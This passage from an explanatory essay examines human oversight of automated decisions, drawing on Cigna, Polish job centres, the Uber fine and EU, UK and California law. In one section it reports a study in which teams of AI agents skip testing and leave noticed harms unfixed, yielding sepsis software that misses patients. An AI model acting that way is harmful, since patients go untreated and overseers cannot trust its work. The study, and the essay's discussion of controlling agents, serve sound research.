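Careful review would have defeated the purpose of the system. Former executives said that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims without reviewing them. When Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to PxDx in 2014, it expected to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refused claim. That is less than the cost of an ordinary denial. Alan Muney, the doctor whose team created PxDx, defended it by saying that manual review would require many more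 doctors and that everyone gains when health care costs fall.

The Cigna Group's *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* disputes the reporting. According to the company, PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, applies after treatment, and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. It says doctors can resubmit refused claims with a corrected diagnosis code. The company denies that medical directors have any incentive to refuse claims, and says that the software only matches codes and uses no AI.

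If the 300,000 denials were the remaining 6%, PxDx paid about 4.7 million claims in the same two months. That is a good defence of the software as a quick way to pay bills, but it does not answer the complaint about the doctors. Cigna says its medical directors review claims with mismatched codes, while former employees say nobody opened the file. The published figures do not show how many denials were wrong. Some may have been correct and others may have resulted from a mistyped code, but a doctor who sees no records cannot tell the difference, whether or not the software counts as AI.

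Patients sued, and in 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of the case to proceed. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that some of the health plans required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors met this requirement by using the software. The judge rejected a reading that let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", but has not ruled on whether the patients' allegations are true. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides proposed a timetable in which they would still be arguing in March 2027 over whether the case can cover other patients.

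### Poland's unemployment profiles

From 2014, counsellors in Polish job centres interviewed each unemployed person, and software sorted people into three profiles that determined what help they could apply for. About a third were placed in the third profile, which in practice usually meant no help. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that counsellors could change the profile but did so in only 0.58% of cases, although 49.3% of counsellors had done it at least once.

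The labour ministry had a reason to want few changes. Critics had complained that the old system allowed arbitrary decisions and treated people differently from one region to another, and the ministry promoted the software as a way to standardise decisions. But the process for changing a profile discouraged counsellors from disagreeing with the software. They had to type a justification, and they saw a green on-screen warning that the system recorded every change. Each counsellor had an average of 234 unemployed people in 2014, and the average interview that December took 5.2 minutes. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* adds that staff mostly lacked time to consider the results in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

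The 0.58% nevertheless understates how much the counsellors influenced the outcome. One question was about obstacles to taking up work, and none of its 22 permitted answers covered homelessness. Some counsellors ticked "too much competition" for a homeless person, while others looked for a related problem on the list, such as poor health. Still others made sure that the person ended up in the third profile whatever the automatic score. Counsellors could change the output by changing the input, without recording an override. The unemployed person could not see the permitted answers or correct the counsellor's choice.

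Practice also varied between offices. In many areas the computer effectively made the decision, while in others staff treated its result as one part of a broader assessment. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) concludes in *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same system, that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all shape how well frontline staff oversee such software. Poland's constitutional court ruled against the scheme in 2018, finding that parliament should have set out in law what data the scheme used, and the government then decided to abolish it.

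### What an override rate can show

It is tempting to read a rate of 0.58% as proof that staff were rubber-stamping or that the software was nearly always right. The rate alone supports neither conclusion. In each of these three hypothetical offices, reviewers override 580 of 100,000 outputs:

| | Careful review of a good system | Almost no review of a poor system | Random overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
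| System's accuracy | 99% | 80% | 95% |
| Errors before review | 1,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Errors corrected | 500 | 580 | 29 |
| Right outputs spoiled | 80 | 0 | 551 |
| Errors after review | 580 | 19,420 | 5,522 |

The reviewers in the first office catch half of the system's errors. Those in the second are always right when they intervene, but they miss 97% of the errors. Those in the third make the decisions worse. A high override rate is no better as evidence of effective oversight, since the American bail judges who overrode their algorithm in 18% of cases mostly did worse than the algorithm would have done alone.

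Other information can narrow the possibilities. In Poland, 80% of job centres told the government that the system should be changed, and the national audit office found that it was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. Agreement is therefore unlikely to explain why counsellors left so many profiles unchanged. At Cigna, the average time per claim, 1.2 seconds, is more informative than any override rate, because nobody can read a medical file that quickly. A long time per case would be weaker evidence of careful review, since a caseworker may leave a file open while doing something else.

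The benefits agency would need its random audit of claims to find out which of the three offices it resembles. It should not set its caseworkers a target for overrides, because they could meet it by choosing the overrides that were quickest to justify, without catching any more errors.

### Blame for the nearest person

A reviewer who lacks the power to prevent an error may still get the blame for it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such people to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator takes the moral and legal blame when a complex automated system fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Accounts of the accident stressed the operators' mistakes,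 although a control-room light had misled them about a valve that was stuck open.

The four conditions help explain why such blame is misplaced. Sterz and colleagues hold that people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. A caseworker whose quota allows 10 overrides a day is not responsible for an eleventh mistake in the same way as the manager who set the quota. Responsibility can also be shared, so a careless agency is still responsible when the caseworker was careless too.

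Reviewers may notice their own lack of control. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on human oversight involving a drone crash, found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between their actions and the crash. A patient whose insurer refuses to pay sees only the result. Cigna's denial letters carried a medical director's signature, which made each denial look like one doctor's considered judgement. However, Elish's account only partly fits those doctors if they could have insisted on seeing the files and chose not to.

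Fear of blame can also make reviewers follow the software even when its flag looks wrong, because accepting is safer for their jobs. If a caseworker overrides a correct flag, the agency loses money and the file shows who was responsible. If the caseworker accepts a mistaken flag, the claimant bears the loss and the caseworker can point to the recommendation.

### Requiring evidence, or designing for distrust

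*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and others require meaningful human involvement. Green argues that all of them assume people can oversee algorithms well, which the evidence does not support. The policies can then do harm by making flawed systems look safe and letting agencies and vendors avoid accountability for them.

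Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case and decide whether to approve it. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) extends the criticism to suppliers and commentators who mention a "human in the loop" to make a product look good. It suggests asking what effect the human has and what evidence there is for it.

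Under Green's proposal, the benefits agency could not count its caseworkers as a safeguard until a trial had shown that they corrected enough mistaken flags. Such a trial would have exposed an arrangement like Cigna's immediately. But its evidence can go out of date when the supplier updates the system or managers raise a quota, so approval would have to lapse after major changes. Public approval is also slow, and in the meantime the agency would keep using its existing process, which may be worse and has not been tested either.

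Johann Laux responds differently to the same evidence in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024). Laux accepts that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives, and wants institutions to be designed with this in mind, as democratic institutions are for people in office. Laux argues that the safeguards should depend on whether a person helps make the decision or corrects it afterwards. Laux's principles include requiring overseers to justify their actions, giving them mandates that expire, having groups make decisions, and making overseers answerable to others.

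At the benefits agency, this might mean moving caseworkers off flag review every few months and using auditors who do not report to the managers responsible for output targets. Laux's design is more practical than Green's for systems already in use, but its principles come from democratic theory and it still needs testing. Group decisions especially need testing, because Skitka's pairs of students made as many errors as students working alone. Laux's and Green's proposals are compatible, since an agency could build such institutions and then have to show that they work.

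### Three layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues, who include Laux, divide the work between real-time, systemic and compliance oversight. At the benefits agency, the three layers could look like this:

| Layer | Who does it | What they see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Caseworkers | One claim and its records | Override the output or report a suspected fault |
| Systemic | Analysts and the supplier's engineers | Overrides, appeals and audited samples | Change the threshold, retrain the system or exclude a type of claim |
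| Compliance | An officer independent of the benefits managers | Complaints, audits and time per case | Order changes or a halt |

The connections between the layers matter most. In one hospital example, a radiologist notices that an AI tool has missed something and corrects the report. A clinical safety officer looks for similar errors in other patients, and a governance committee limits the tool to certain groups of patients. The clinical lead then suspends it for the affected conditions and informs the supplier. If the radiologist had no way to reach the safety officer, the first patient would get a correct report, but the tool would keep making the same error with others. Robodebt lacked such a connection because tribunal members could correct individual debts but could not make the department stop averaging incomes.

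Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two people were both formally responsible for oversight, so each might leave it to the other. They showed that the template can uncover gaps on paper, but did not measure whether closing them prevents harm.

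### AI agents that take thousands of actions

Suppose the agency replaces its recommendation software with an AI agent that reads files, requests documents, writes letters and updates records. If the agent takes 40 actions per claim, it will take four million a year. Approving each one in 15 seconds would take almost 16,700 hours a year, and 15 seconds is too short to judge an important action.

Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of its permission requests. Like an override rate, this figure is ambiguous, because most of the requests may have deserved approval. Anthropic also found that experienced users let the agent work without asking in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but interrupted it more often. Many people evidently stop approving individual actions and supervise the whole task instead.

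An alternative is to reserve human approval for actions that could do serious harm or are hard to undo. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, distinguish low-risk actions that only read information from high-consequence actions that change something. They recommend that software check every action against what a person has actually delegated to the agent. People should also be able to see what the agent did, intervene while it is working and contest the result afterwards. The agency could divide the agent's work as follows:

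- The agent can read a claimant's file without asking, as long as the file belongs to a claim it is handling and the system logs the access.
- It can draft letters and add notes, which are easy to correct, and staff check a random sample of them.
- It cannot stop a payment or change a bank account until a caseworker has approved the action.

If the agent proposed to stop 6,700 payments a year, caseworkers would need about 2,230 hours to spend 20 minutes on each. Checking 600 of the easily corrected actions for ten minutes each would add 100 hours. If one in 200 of those actions was faulty, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one faulty action. Together, the two kinds of check would take about a seventh of the time needed to glance at every action.

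An action may be easier to undo for the agency than for the claimant. The agency can easily restore a payment, but a claimant evicted in the meantime does not get the flat back. Managers can make some actions safer by delaying them, for example by giving the claimant a fortnight's notice before a payment stops. Actions that are harmless individually can also cause harm together, as when an agent asks a claimant for one more document each week and never decides the claim. Surapani and colleagues consider how to limit such combined effects one of the main unsolved problems, so somebody still has to review whole tasks as well as single actions.

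### Diffusion of responsibility among agents

A team of agents may also produce an unsafe result even when each agent does its own part acceptably. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Catching that many cases in the test data would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between missing patients and overspending.

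In each team, a manager agent divided the work among eight agents that wrote the code. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about one point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. An organisation therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent or from the team's results on another task.

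Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data or to fix problems they had noticed outside their own part. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference fell to about four points after the researchers took account of whether any agent had tested the software, noticed harm and tried to fix it. The explanation worked less well for the news task, where these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

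Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions stressed safety, and neither did telling every agent that it was personally responsible for the whole system. The best results came when the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing up the work and one agent was made responsible for the safety of the complete system, with authority to change any part of it. This combination brought the teams close to single-agent behaviour on both tasks, except for one model on the news task.

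The study tested only Claude models and treated the single agent's choice between safety and cost as the right one. Its evidence about causes is weaker than its evidence about remedies, because the researchers assigned the remedies themselves but relied on another AI model to judge from the transcripts whether agents had ignored a problem. That model already knew how many patients each run had missed, which may have influenced its judgements, although it had to support them with quotations.

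No people took part in the teams, so the experiment cannot show how well a human would do as safety lead, but it suggests that person would need time and authority. Someone who approved the eight pieces of code separately could miss the same failure the agents missed, because it appears only when the finished software runs on patients' records. The agency should therefore give one person the time to test complete claims from start to finish and the authority to stop the whole team of agents.

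## What the law accepts as meaningful human involvement

An agency that gives its reviewers too little time or authority may also be breaking the law. In the EU, the UK and California, a decision can count as automated even if a person signed it, when that person had no real part in making it. None of these laws sets a minimum review time.

In the earlier example, a claimant changes jobs and her old employer is late in closing its payroll record. The system flags her claim because she appears to have two employers at once. Twenty seconds later, a caseworker clicks "accept" without opening the payroll record, and her payments stop.

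### Three questions under Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR covers this case if there was a decision about her, it rested solely on automated processing, and it had legal or similarly significant effects on her. Stopping her payments is a decision, and it has a legal effect because the law entitles her to the money. An automatic reminder to send in a form would not meet that threshold.

Any dispute would be about the word "solely", since a caseworker did click. The EU's national data protection authorities say in guidance revised in 2018 that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. For the review to be more than a token gesture, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If a token review counted, any organisation could avoid the rule by paying somebody to click. This caseworker had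 the authority but looked at nothing except the flag, so the decision was still solely automated.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) lists three exceptions under which an automated decision can still be lawful: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it and provides adequate safeguards, or the person has consented. A benefits agency would normally need the second exception to stop payments without first involving a caseworker; otherwise, a caseworker must really make the decision.

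### When a score is already a decision

In December 2023, in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected an argument similar to one the agency might make, that the flag was only advice. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, had given a bank a score predicting how likely a customer was to repay a loan, and the bank refused the loan. When the customer asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the company gave only general information and said that the bank made the decision.

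The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the duty to explain the score would have fallen on the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

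Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment as applying even where the person making the final decision has real power to decide differently. This reading makes the test harder to pass, because the agency cannot rely on its caseworkers' right to override the flag and has to consider how far they actually depend on it.

The court did not say how strong the reliance must be, and the share of flags that caseworkers follow is not enough on its own to show whether they rely on them too heavily. In the agency's original system, only 27% of flags are right, so caseworkers who followed 95% of them could hardly be checking them. In the improved version, about 80% are right, so careful caseworkers would follow most of them. It is better to ask what each caseworker relied on. Someone who opens the payroll record and confirms that both jobs are current is relying on the record, even if the flag prompted them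 to look.

### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined Uber €824,990,000 over driver suspensions that, according to the AP, no person reviewed at all. It is the largest penalty so far for breaking Article 22. *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that only Meta had received a larger fine under the GDPR, of €1.2 billion.

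The case began in France, where the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, brought a complaint on behalf of 171 French drivers. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French data protection authority CNIL, dates the complaint to 2020, with additions in 2021. The AP took over the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the Dutch data protection authority's findings about Uber's practices from 2018 to 2022. When Uber's software suspected a driver of fraud or found their customer ratings too low, it temporarily deactivated the driver's account. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were inactive. The authority found that Uber had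 made fully automated decisions that the GDPR prohibits and had not told drivers enough about them. Uber has since stopped both violations.

A person might have judged some of the suspicions differently. According to Stanciuc, the software classified some drivers as having taken detours to raise the fare and others as having accepted trips they did not intend to complete. A driver who took a detour around a closed road could have explained this to a reviewer in a minute. Monique Verdier, the AP's deputy chair, said that a human should have looked at these decisions first.

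The GDPR caps fines at 4% of worldwide annual turnover. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) puts Uber's 2025 turnover at about €44.5 billion, so the fine is roughly 46% of the maximum. The AP has not said how much of the fine is for the automated decisions and how much is for the lack of information, or how many drivers the software deactivated across Europe.

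Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. The company says that the suspensions were usually brief and that it has never permanently deactivated an account without human review. The length of a suspension bears on whether its effects were significant. Uber's argument about brevity would be persuasive for a ten-minute suspension, but much less so for one that cost a full-time driver a week's income. The published summaries do not give the lengths.

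The second argument contradicts the AP's finding about permanent deactivations, so the court will need evidence of who reviewed them and how. A reviewer's name on each file may not be enough. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Uber in a separate lawsuit by drivers the company had dismissed for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed those cases, but the court was not satisfied that their role had been much more than symbolic.

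### What the AI Act requires of providers and deployers

Article 22 applies to individual decisions, whether they are made using AI or simple arithmetic. The AI Act regulates AI systems and the organisations that supply or use them. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, including deciding on public benefits, assessing creditworthiness and selecting job applicants.

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its outputs correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or override an output and stop the system. The benefits agency's supplier would therefore have to explain what a flag means and give caseworkers a way to reject it.

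Article 26 requires the agency, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The agency must also follow the supplier's instructions, monitor how the system works and keep its logs for at least six months. The article sets no limit on workload. A lawyer for the claimant could argue that a caseworker with 60 flags to clear in a day lacks the "necessary support", but the agency could reply that the Act doesn't mention quotas.

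Laux and Ruschemeier criticise how the Act divides these duties. The Act mentions automation bias only in Article 14, which binds the provider, although the deployer controls many causes of the bias, such as workload, training and how managers hold staff accountable. Article 14 also requires only that reviewers can remain aware of the bias. A provider might conclude that a notice on the screen is enough, but experiments with such warnings give little reason to think one would help caseworkers tell correct flags from incorrect ones.

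The two lawyers argue for a stricter reading. They say a provider must check whether its measures work, because Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, and that Article 26 should oblige deployers to address the causes they control. They also note that the Act names no bias other than automation bias. A provider could satisfy the wording by making reviewers suspicious of every output, which would lead them to override more correct ones. The lawyers want the technical standards under the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI, so the requirements can change with the evidence.

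The Act's cautious wording is defensible because researchers still disagree about what reduces automation bias, and a law that prescribed one remedy for every high-risk system could make an ineffective measure compulsory. But that uncertainty does not explain why the Act places no explicit duty on deployers to deal with a known cause of this bias, such as excessive workload.

Some systems are exempt from these duties. Under Article 6(3), a provider can decide that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk, for example because it only checks a completed human assessment and is not meant to replace or influence it without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may defer to such a system whatever its provider intended, and that no authority checks the provider's assessment beforehand. The exemption probably would not cover the benefits system, because a listed system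 that profiles people is always high-risk under the Act.

Complying with the AI Act also does not guarantee compliance with Article 22. A caseworker could have an override button, a training certificate and a warning about automation bias, and still accept the flag on a claimant after 20 seconds.

### When the AI Act's duties begin

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them without changing their wording. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as benefits and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

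The Official Journal records that Parliament voted on this regulation on 16 June 2026 and that the Council, which represents the member states, decided on 29 June. The adoption date of 29 May in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, therefore cannot be correct. The regulation is dated 8 July. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, gives 27 July as the day it entered into force, six days before the original deadline.

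The EU justified the delay partly by the lack of technical standards. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers providers' quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU has only bought time and that its demands on high-risk systems are excessive. The charge of excess is less convincing for human oversight, where the Act's main weakness is that it does not specify how much oversight is enough.

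A provider that has put at least one unit of a system on the market before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The provider could therefore have a reason to leave a poor review screen unchanged, because redesigning it might end the exemption. The 2024 version of the Act set a final deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

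The regulation also weakened a general duty that already applied. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who used AI understood it well enough. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, but don't have to guarantee any particular level of it. Article 26 still sets the stricter requirement of "necessary competence" for high-risk systems.

None of this changed Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it in a separate bill that would list when organisations may use automated decisions. The bill would also clarify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. The regulation that delayed the AI Act did not include these changes, and it states that the AI Act does not affect the GDPR.

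### The UK's looser rule

The UK has gone further than the EU in allowing automated decisions. Since 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR have replaced the old Article 22. *Humans in the Loop*, from LOTI, a body that advises London councils on technology, quotes the new definition, under which a decision is solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Article 22A adds that anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling.

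The definition is close to how EU regulators already read "solely", but the consequences differ. Organisations no longer need one of the three exceptions to automate a significant decision, as Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* explained while the change was before Parliament. They can generally do so if they offer safeguards such as human intervention and a way to challenge the result. Article 22B keeps stricter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A British agency could therefore stop the claimant's payments without a caseworker if it used only her payroll data, but it would need a stronger legal basis if her claim involved a disability.

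Article 22D lets a minister specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement. This power could give organisations a clear standard, but a government could also use it to approve a weak one.

Computer Weekly reports that Silkie Carlo, who directs the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told a parliamentary committee that the new law had "decimated" protection against automated decisions. One advantage of the change is that an agency that may lawfully automate a decision has less reason to pay caseworkers to approve it as a formality, and can employ them to hear objections instead. Whether claimants gain depends on how well that later review works.

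The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), addresses recruitment in *Meaningful human involvement*. The ICO considers human involvement meaningful if people make the final decision to progress or reject every candidate, not just those with high scores. Helping to design or configure the scoring model is not enough.

In selective review, people see only the cases where the system's confidence is low. When the system stops a payment and no caseworker sees the claim, that is an automated decision, and in the EU the agency would need a statute that allows it. Having a caseworker glance at each of these claims would satisfy neither law and could add errors.

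### The Joint Committee's stricter test

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights would demand more of reviewers. As Crick describes the test in the committee's September 2026 report, a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

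The committee's standard fits the psychological evidence better than the others do, but that evidence also makes it hard to meet. Even experienced professionals are influenced by a recommendation they see before forming their own view, so a caseworker who reads the whole file after seeing the flag may still not judge it independently. The safest way to comply would be to have caseworkers decide before they see the flag, though this takes more time. The word "simply" also allows a less demanding reading, under which the flag can influence caseworkers as long as they also weigh the evidence themselves.

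The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) also objects that powerful technology companies can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to find and prevent harm. It calls for a dedicated AI law and a new regulator. Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026) counts 20 recommendations, including due diligence duties for developers as well as deployers. None of them is law, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says the government's deadline to respond passed without any commitments.

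### California's three requirements

California has the most concrete definition. Its privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must:

- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision;
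- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The rules apply to larger businesses, not public agencies, and cover significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing, jobs and health care. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

Many token reviews would fail the second requirement. If former employees described Cigna's process accurately, its medical directors would fail this requirement because they signed denials without opening patients' files. Cigna's software only matched codes, but that would not matter because California's definition does not depend on whether the technology is AI. However, the regulations do not specify how thorough the analysis must be, and a business will usually be the first to judge whether its reviewers meet the standard.

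The table compares how four caseworkers would probably fare under the same rules. The results are interpretations, since courts have not yet tested most of these cases.

| What the caseworker does | GDPR Article 22 | UK Article 22A | California | Joint Committee's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the flag after 20 seconds | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Reads the whole file but cannot override | Fails | Probably fails | Fails | Unclear |
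| Reads the whole file after seeing the flag, and can override | Passes, unless the flag still largely settles the result | Probably passes | Passes | Doubtful |
| Decides from the file before seeing the flag | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

### What would prove that a person decided

The GDPR requires organisations to demonstrate that they comply, so the agency should be able to show what its caseworker did. Laux and Ruschemeier consider it almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human really made a decision. The claimant sees only a letter, which would look the same whether the caseworker spent 20 seconds or 20 minutes on her claim.

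The best evidence that a caseworker was meaningfully involved in a single decision is a record of which documents they opened, when they opened them and why they agreed with the flag. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but those logs need not show what the reviewer read. The Act requires logs to identify the people who checked a match only for certain systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces. An agency that wants to prove meaningful involvement will therefore have to record more than the Act requires.

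Even a good record of the review cannot show what the caseworker was thinking. One caseworker might open the payroll record, leave it on the screen unread for five minutes and then follow the flag. Another might read it carefully but misunderstand the end date, and that caseworker's involvement would be meaningful even though the decision was wrong.

Patterns across many decisions are better evidence than a single decision. Laux and Ruschemeier note that one decision can seldom prove automation bias, and that recreating the conditions in an experiment after a dispute has begun would be slow and expensive. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine training, workload and time stamps. In the agency with a quota of 60 flags a day, an expert might find that caseworkers never overrode more than ten a day, however many flags were mistaken. That would suggest that the quota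 determined the outcome of many claims.

The agency could avoid an expensive reconstruction by collecting evidence as it goes. It could hide the recommendation from some caseworkers for a random sample of flagged claims. If they stopped 30% of those payments, while colleagues who saw the recommendation stopped 85%, the recommendation would be changing the result in more than half of cases. That would be strong evidence that caseworkers "draw strongly" on it in the sense of the SCHUFA judgment. If the figures were 30% and 33%, the agency could show that its caseworkers were largely deciding for themselves.

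People will sometimes disagree about what an unbiased reviewer would have done. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of hiring software whose provider treats a group's selection rate as fair if it is at least 80% of the highest group rate. The software selects four of ten men and three of ten women for interview, so the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. A manager who approves the list may have deferred to the software, or may have reasonably decided that a difference of one candidate does not show unfairness. The manager must apply discrimination law, which does not depend on the provider's threshold.

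Another problem is that most of these rules examine how the reviewer worked, not whether the review helped. The EDPS (2025) instead defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. Caseworkers who know the rules, read every file and have full authority, yet introduce more errors than they correct, would satisfy California's definition but not the EDPS's. Laux and Ruschemeier's reading of "effective" oversight would bring the AI Act closer to the EDPS's approach, but no court has adopted it.

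Passing the test can also leave the affected person with fewer rights. The safeguards in Article 22 and its British replacement apply only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. If the caseworker had read the payroll record carefully but misunderstood it, the claimant would have lost the same money and would not have had those safeguards. She would have had to challenge the decision under other law, such as her right to appeal against a refusal of benefits.

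## Why people need to challenge decisions even from accurate systems

Whether a claimant should be able to challenge a decision is both a moral and a legal question, and it gets harder to answer as systems improve. The improved benefits system decides 99.5% of claims correctly, so a manager could reasonably ask why the agency should still pay for appeals.

### Three rights that are easily confused

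According to *The right to human decision*, governments with authority over most of the world's population have endorsed some form of a right to have people make important decisions. The phrase covers several different demands:

- A *right to a human decision* means that a person decides the case in the first place. Affected people may have to ask for this, or the law may ban machines from making that kind of decision.
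- A *right to human review* lets a machine decide first, but a person must reconsider the result if the affected person asks.
- A *right to contest by any effective means* requires that affected people can learn the reasons, present evidence and arguments, and get a wrong decision changed. It leaves open who, or what, hears the challenge.

An agency can respect one of these rights and ignore the others. If caseworkers decide every claim but never consider objections, claimants get a human decision they cannot contest. Claimants can also contest a mistake without any human review, for example when software accepts a corrected payroll record and restores the payment. *Data Justice in Practice* (2022) lists the opportunity to deal with a human being as a separate right, which a helpline could satisfy even if its staff had no power to change anything.

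### Facts that only the claimant knows

The improved system still wrongly flags 490 people a year, and each of them bears the full loss from an error that hardly affects the average. Many also have information the system lacks, such as the date an old job ended. If considering such information at a hearing would correct more errors than it adds, at a reasonable cost, the agency should offer hearings.

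*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) discusses a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance because of an automated background check. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious official looked into the result.

Appeals differ from routine review because claimants bring new evidence and choose which decisions to reopen. When caseworkers checked every flag in the earlier example, total errors rose from 510 to 661. Suppose instead that 60% of the 490 wrongly flagged claimants appeal, but only 10% of the 1,980 correctly flagged ones do. If the appeals office upholds 80% of the sound appeals and 15% of the unsound ones, it corrects 235 errors and adds 30, so total errors fall from 510 to 305.

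Huq doubts that appeals would separate people so clearly, because those with false or weak claims will also appeal and officials cannot easily identify them. If 30% of both groups appealed, the same office would correct 118 errors and introduce 89 new ones. If a quarter of the unsound appeals succeeded, it would introduce 149 and make the agency less accurate. So this argument depends on who appeals and how well the office judges evidence.

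Huq also argues that new facts are often irrelevant, because many laws fix in advance which facts count. This argument applies to a claimant who wants an exception, but not to one whose employer recorded the wrong end date, because the law already makes that date relevant. Huq suggests improving the data for everyone, which is sensible for common errors. But to anticipate every rare error, the agency would have to ask all its claimants about hospital stays, family breakdowns and other matters that most would rather keep private.

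### Disputes about the rule

*Arguing with AI* (Diakopoulos, 2026) gives the example of a bank that refuses someone a loan. The bank's *explanation* is that the applicant's debt-to-income ratio exceeds a threshold. Its *justification* is that lending above the threshold would break its responsible lending policy and leave the applicant with debt they can't afford. The applicant can dispute the explanation by showing that the figures are wrong, or the justification by arguing that fair lending principles should override the policy.

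Better accuracy can resolve only the dispute about the figures, because an accuracy test takes the threshold as given.

In 2020 the International Baccalaureate, which runs an international school qualification, cancelled final exams for 175,000 students because of the pandemic. It estimated their grades from coursework and past data, including data about each school. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* reports that students could not appeal the predicted part of their grades. A student at a school with poor past results could object to that part even if the estimates were accurate on average, because she thinks a grade should reflect her own work.

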